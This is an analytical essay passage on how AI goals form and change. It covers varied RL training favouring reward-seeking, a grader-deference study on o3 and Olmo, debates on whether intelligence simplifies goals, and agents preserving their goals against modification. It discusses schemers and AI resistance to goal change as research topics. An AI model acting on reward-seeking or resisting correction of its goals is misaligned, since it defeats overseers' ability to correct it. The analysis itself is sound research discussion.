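Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments over those that work in only one.

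A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1 if the strategy earned reward in that round, and that a general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of a habit suited to one environment. After 300 rounds in that environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the general strategy still has a millionth of the habit's weight. If the 300 rounds are split equally among ten environments, each local habit earns reward in only 30 rounds, while the general strategy earns it in all 300. The general strategy's weight then grows about 150 billion times more than any one habit's, and ends up about 150,000 times larger.

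A factor of a million is about 20 bits, so variety easily overcomes a 20-bit disadvantage in this example. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model of reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about what will earn reward and then does it. Even if this reasoning is very unlikely at first, enough variety in training makes it dominant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

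The same mechanism would work against list-like goals. If an agent wants a different thing in each environment, each part of its goal receives only a fraction of the training, while a concept that covers every environment receives all of it. But that concept may not be the one the developers intended. "Whatever the grader rewards" covers every environment by definition, just as it covered all 52 biases in Marks and colleagues' experiment.

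Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader and some other authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The two models differ in both training and ability, and either could explain the different results. A model that sides with its grader may also be following a habit of deference, so the test doesn't show whether pleasing the grader is its final goal.

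Varied training counteracts a goal that changes at a set date only if the training also varies the date. Suppose an agent whose goal is to collect grue gems trains in simulated markets, some of them set after t. If it believes the simulated dates, it will start to collect blue gems in those later markets, and training can correct it.

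## Whether more intelligent agents replace gerrymandered goals with simpler ones

Training that never covers dates after t can't remove the switch from the grue-gem goal, but the agent itself might. As it learns more and thinks harder about what it wants, it could decide to want something simpler.

People sometimes replace their values with simpler ones. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about total welfare and to treat honesty as a means to it. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo uses this as his main example of learning to see one's old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists learning to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

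A physicist has to balance simplicity against fit with the evidence. For values, Ngo describes a similar tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. People strike this balance differently across areas of life. Hardly anyone, for example, feels a need to systematise their taste in food. The grue-gem agent would become a green-gem agent only if it cared enough about simplicity to give up all the blue gems it would otherwise have collected.

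### The argument from compression

Ngo later developed a more radical version of this idea, in which intelligence drives an AI's goals towards "squiggles", Yudkowsky's name for small physical patterns that mean nothing to people. Ngo was trying to reconstruct an argument of Yudkowsky's in terms that made sense to him. He presented it for examination, without claiming that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would.

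The argument has three premises:

1. More intelligent agents compress their representations more.
2. The simplest goals are broad in scope and decomposable, meaning that an agent can score small parts of the world separately and add up the results.
3. The pressure to compress also acts on goals, and continues as agents become more intelligent, so their goals converge on the simplest ones.

The first premise depends on viewing intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. For example, someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Ngo supports the second premise by pointing out that a goal about the squiggles in one room is more complicated than it looks, because the agent has to decide what counts as the room. The region "everywhere that a light signal from here could reach" has a cleaner boundary.

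Rewards in training might keep a goal from changing, which would make the third premise false. But a schemer earns much the same reward whatever its goal is, so training would do little to stop its goal from becoming simpler.

Both gem collectors already have decomposable goals, since each gem adds one point a day regardless of the others. But both goals also mention a vault, which is no better defined than a room. If the argument is right, the pressure that removed an arbitrary date would then remove the vault, and eventually the gems, even from the green-gem goal.

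### Why goals might escape the pressure

Ngo raised several objections to his own argument, one of which is that compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, but a chemist who had to derive everything from it would take far too long. Intelligent agents therefore keep detailed facts alongside the theory that explains them. For example, a park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the animals in the park. The ranger can now sort their behaviour under headings such as "costly signalling" and make better guesses about new species that move in, but has more to remember than before.

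Ngo therefore replaced compression with "systematicity", roughly how far an agent could rederive its detailed representations from a few simple ones at the top of a hierarchy. He admits he can't rigorously justify the claim that intelligence increases it. The change also weakens the case for squiggles. A hierarchical world model has concepts at many scales, and Ngo had already suggested in *Value systematization* that "maximising power" might be a fairly simple value even for a superintelligence. The grue-gem agent's date would be isolated in such a hierarchy, since nothing higher up explains it, but so are many of the ranger's facts, which the ranger keeps because they are useful.

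Another objection is that the pressure toward simplicity may act only on beliefs, because goals don't have to match reality. Ngo answers that beliefs and goals are not sharply distinct. Wanting to buy sapphires as a means to an end is much like believing that it would be good to buy them, and perhaps final goals are also beliefs about what is good, in some vague sense of "good". He adds that an agent will struggle to act coherently if it has many conflicting goals and no easy way to resolve the conflicts.

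One critic of strong orthogonality has put the point about fuzziness mathematically. A standard rational agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w), where the sum runs over possible states of the world w

Here P is the agent's probability for a state and U is the utility of the action's outcome in that state. Only their product affects the choice. Suppose one jeweller thinks a mine is as likely to flood as to stay dry, and cares equally about profits in both cases. Another thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a flood, but cares a quarter as much about profits if the mine floods as if it stays dry. They will make the same decisions.

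But the two jewellers differ once they start to learn. Records of past floods will change the second jeweller's 80 per cent but not the quarter. Pressure on beliefs therefore needn't carry over to goals, even if nobody can tell a belief from a goal by looking at a single decision. The date in the grue-gem agent's goal is like the quarter, because no record of emeralds bears on it.

### Shorter statements and different goals

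A commenter on Ngo's argument objected that Ngo had confused a goal with the statement of it. An AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 might want it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once the AI learns the concept of an even number, it can state this goal in two words, but it will still accept exactly the same numbers. The commenter thought that a more intelligent agent finds shorter ways to state nearly everything, rather than looking through the possible goals and picking the simplest.

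The two statements agree only on the numbers the AI started with. If someone adds 12 to the choices, an AI that still uses the list will ignore it, while one that wants even numbers will accept it. Restating a goal can therefore change what an agent does in new situations. The grue-gem goal has no shorter statement, because grue is gerrymandered only as long as no useful concept covers it. A better ontology might shorten the references to green and blue, but that would shorten the green-gem agent's goal too.

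Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. A more intelligent creature may compress each idea and still have more complexity overall because it has many more ideas. These creatures also differ in their bodies and ways of life, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of intelligence, but they are hard to reconcile with a general trend towards simple goals.

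Ngo replied that some goals fit badly into a better ontology. Someone who thinks the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that the earth is round, they could keep this goal only by maintaining a whole imaginary physics in which the earth has an edge. Ngo thinks they would more naturally adopt a related goal that is simple in their new terms, such as reaching one of the poles or going into space. Several old goals might turn into "go into space", and nobody could tell from the new goal which old one it came from.

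Goals about air have a milder version of this problem. Air is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 1 per cent argon, so someone who used to think of it as a basic substance has to decide whether a slightly different mixture still counts as air.

In both of Ngo's examples, the goal depends on a concept that turned out to be mistaken or vague. The grue-gem goal is an odd combination of concepts that work well, and most of them still work after the agent learns physics. The exception is the date, because under relativity, observers who move differently disagree about what is happening "now" in distant places. If the agent opened a second vault in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, someone sitting still and someone walking past toward Andromeda would disagree by about four days about when that vault reached t.

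The green-gem agent never faces this question. The grue-gem agent can answer it without giving up the switch by adding "as judged by an observer at rest in the first vault at the moment of the switch" to its goal, which takes a few more pointers.

### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named this kind of problem an ontological crisis, which happens when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its utility function may no longer be well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

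His solution is to translate states of the new model back into states of the old one. Let φ(r | s) be the probability that a new state s corresponds to an old state r. The agent then values s at

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r), where the sum runs over the old states r

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations between the models, one in each direction, that make each model match the other as closely as possible. The models should match on what each action does and on what the agent will observe.

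De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and treated the new middle square as about equally likely to be the old second or third. The agent still wants to stand only at the right end, as one would hope.

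The same translation also works on odder goals. Suppose that the agent had wanted to stand on either the first or the third of the four squares:

| Original goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First or third square | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The odd goal becomes blurred in the middle, but no simpler. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what the agent wants, so his method has no built-in preference for ordinary goals. However, he calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

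A reader of de Blanc's paper proposed a variation in which simplicity plays a part. Many utility functions over the new states agree on average with the old one, and the agent would choose among them by further preferences, such as for functions that are smooth, symmetrical or quick to compute. But this only fills in details that the old goal left open. Every utility function that agrees on average with the grue-gem goal still has to reward green gems before t and blue gems afterwards.

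### Paperclips and symmetries

The critic who compared beliefs with goals doubts that any translation of old values into a new ontology will be fully satisfactory. On this view, the values have to be warped to fit, so agents that keep improving their ontologies will tend to change their values too. Even an ordinary goal like making paperclips may become unnatural, because the concept of a paperclip is most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence. A far more intelligent agent might find it as contrived as people find grue.

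Ngo's point about hierarchical world models limits this argument. A superintelligence that had to predict what happens in an office would still need the concept of a paperclip, however well it understood particle physics, though it would need the concept less in a world without offices.

The critic also argues from symmetry. People who think carefully about value often notice that they have been treating similar things differently, and then change what they care about. For example, someone might believe that their identity depends on keeping the same atoms in their body, until they learn that swapping an atom for another of the same kind leaves exactly the same configuration. Similarly, the laws of physics are the same before and after t, so the grue-gem agent might come to see its switch at t as arbitrary.

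An agent that wants to keep the same atoms learns from physics that the distinction its wish depends on doesn't exist, which undermines the wish. The grue-gem agent learns nothing comparable, because it has always known that nothing physical happens at t, just as Parfit's hedonist has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. It would drop the switch only if it also wanted its goals to respect the symmetries of physics, and an agent can understand those symmetries perfectly without wanting that.

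### What a simpler goal would save

An agent has almost no reason to simplify its goals to save memory. At $50 a terabyte, the grue-gem goal's ten extra bytes cost half a billionth of a dollar to store. By Bostrom's test for deleting part of a utility function, the agent should keep even a switch that would bring it only one $100 sapphire, unless the chance of getting that sapphire is below 1 in 200 billion. An arbitrary list of villages that takes a million bits would cost about six millionths of a dollar to store.

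After t, however, the part of the goal about green gems will never affect another decision, so the agent can delete it, along with the date, without changing its behaviour. The agent then values only blue gems, though an observer before t would have expected it to value green ones. A grue-like goal with a single switch can therefore become simple without any loss.

Thane Ruthenis made a more general objection in the comments on *Value systematization*. Suppose an agent wants X, Y and Z, and discovers a simpler value W that generates all three. It still wants X, Y and Z, so it has no reason to start wanting W for its own sake. It might use W for quick planning and check occasionally that it was still getting X, Y and Z.

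### Endless borderline cases

Ngo replied to Ruthenis that X, Y and Z are usually less well defined than this suggests. Someone with several moral rules has no settled way to decide cases where they conflict, whereas a more systematic set of values provides one. Ngo also expects an agent that pursues its goal very hard to seek out cases that don't fit its categories. The green-gem agent will soon come across lab-grown emeralds, glass thinly coated with emerald, and stones between green and blue.

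An agent that decided such cases one by one could need far more memory than it takes to store a date. Thirty yes-or-no features that might make a stone a doubtful case can occur in about a billion combinations. Storing a separate arbitrary verdict on each would take about a billion bits, and the agent would also have to spend time reaching those verdicts. A short rule could settle all the cases, and avoiding that use of memory and time is a much better reason to simplify than saving ten bytes.

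But the reason applies almost equally to both collectors. Each has to decide what counts as a gem and where green ends. The grue-gem agent also has to decide where blue ends on the violet side, and what to do about a stone halfway through being dyed when the switch happens. The date causes little other trouble, because it is about as sharp a boundary as a goal could have.

An arbitrary list is harder to extend to new cases. Suppose an agent wants good harvests in a list of villages chosen by coin toss, and one of them merges with a village that isn't on the list. If the agent had wanted good harvests in poor villages, it could check whether the merged village was poor. With a list chosen by coin toss, it has no such test to apply. But it can keep the list and add a rule that a merged village counts if the larger of the two was on the list. This rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits and covers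 every future merger between two villages.

Borderline cases therefore give an agent a reason to complete its goal with simple rules, but not to replace the parts that were already clear. Commenters on *Value systematization* suggested that people can similarly keep their moral rules and add a special case whenever two conflict, much as expert chess players add more and more exceptions to their rules of thumb. They also suggested that people can follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time.

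In Ngo's strongest examples, even the clear part of the goal becomes unclear. Suppose an agent wants one particular gear to keep turning, but the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. The agent may no longer be able to tell where this gear ends and another begins. A much simpler goal would be for whichever gear moves the piston to keep turning. The grue-gem agent doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't care which stones are in its vault as long as they are the right colour.

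### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone murdered, and he can predict that he would kill people if he took it, so he refuses. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would not turn itself into something that cares about living beings, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

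Suppose the grue-gem agent can hold ten gems of either colour in its vault for 1,000 days before t and 1,000 days after. If it keeps its goal, it will score 10,000 points in each period. Switching to wanting only green gems would shorten its goal by ten bytes but halve its score by the standard of its present goal, because it would still score 10,000 before t but nothing afterwards.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Gallow examined this idea using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and found that rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if they are chosen at random.

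Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal. Before its goal changes, the agent takes suitable steps towards it. Afterwards, the agent no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. The agent therefore never neglects something that its current goal requires.

One reader replied to Southan and colleagues with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button, she will lose the goal after the first day and the wall will never be blue. The reader argues that Marian is mistaken when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is neglecting a necessary step.

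Much of this disagreement depends on which goal the agent uses to evaluate the future. According to the same discussion, Everitt and colleagues had already concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current goal. In that case, the grue-gem agent loses 10,000 points by simplifying. It loses nothing if it scores each day by the goal it has that day. But one participant pointed out that an agent maximising this second kind of score would want to give itself very easy goals. It might drop the date from its goal, but it would soon drop the gems as well and want an empty vault instead.

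The argument for goal preservation also assumes that the agent knows what its goal is. Ruthenis notes that people often can't inspect their values directly and have to infer them, so an apparent change of values may be a discovery about them. These inferences can be wrong. A grue-gem agent whose goal was spread across its habits might study its record before t, find that it had only ever collected green gems, and conclude that it wanted green gems. If it then rewrote itself to pursue green gems more efficiently, it would lose the switch at t while trying to preserve its goal.

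Preferring simple explanations helps the agent predict the world, but would have misled it about itself. An agent with an explicit utility function could avoid this mistake by reading the date in it.

### Whether goals could become more complicated

Ngo accepts that AIs will by default resist large changes to their goals, and might even sacrifice some intelligence to avoid them. He notes that this objection applies however intelligent they become. He also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, because the human brain is under more pressure than an artificial network to stay small and learn from limited data.

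Yudkowsky doesn't rely on goals becoming simple. In comments on Ngo's argument, he wrote that squiggles could just as well be large and complicated, like giant mechanical clocks. His case depends on their having no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view.

He does think squiggles are likely to be small, but for a reason unrelated to description length. If each object scores one point, an agent gets the most points from its materials by making the smallest objects that count. The grue-gem agent would likewise prefer the smallest stones that qualified as gems.

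When Ngo asked for a rough number, Yudkowsky guessed there was about a 1 in 4 chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He had never considered the question before and thought his guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

He also wrote that it wouldn't shock him if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution did, and a significant fraction of them might survive the AI's reflection on its goals, although he thought the second step much less likely than the first. Strange, detailed noise might also get into the first version of the process by which an AI reflects on its goals, and stay there. The agent's reasons for preserving its goal could keep the noise in place. If an arbitrary date were part of the goal when the agent first became able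 to protect it, the agent would protect the date too.
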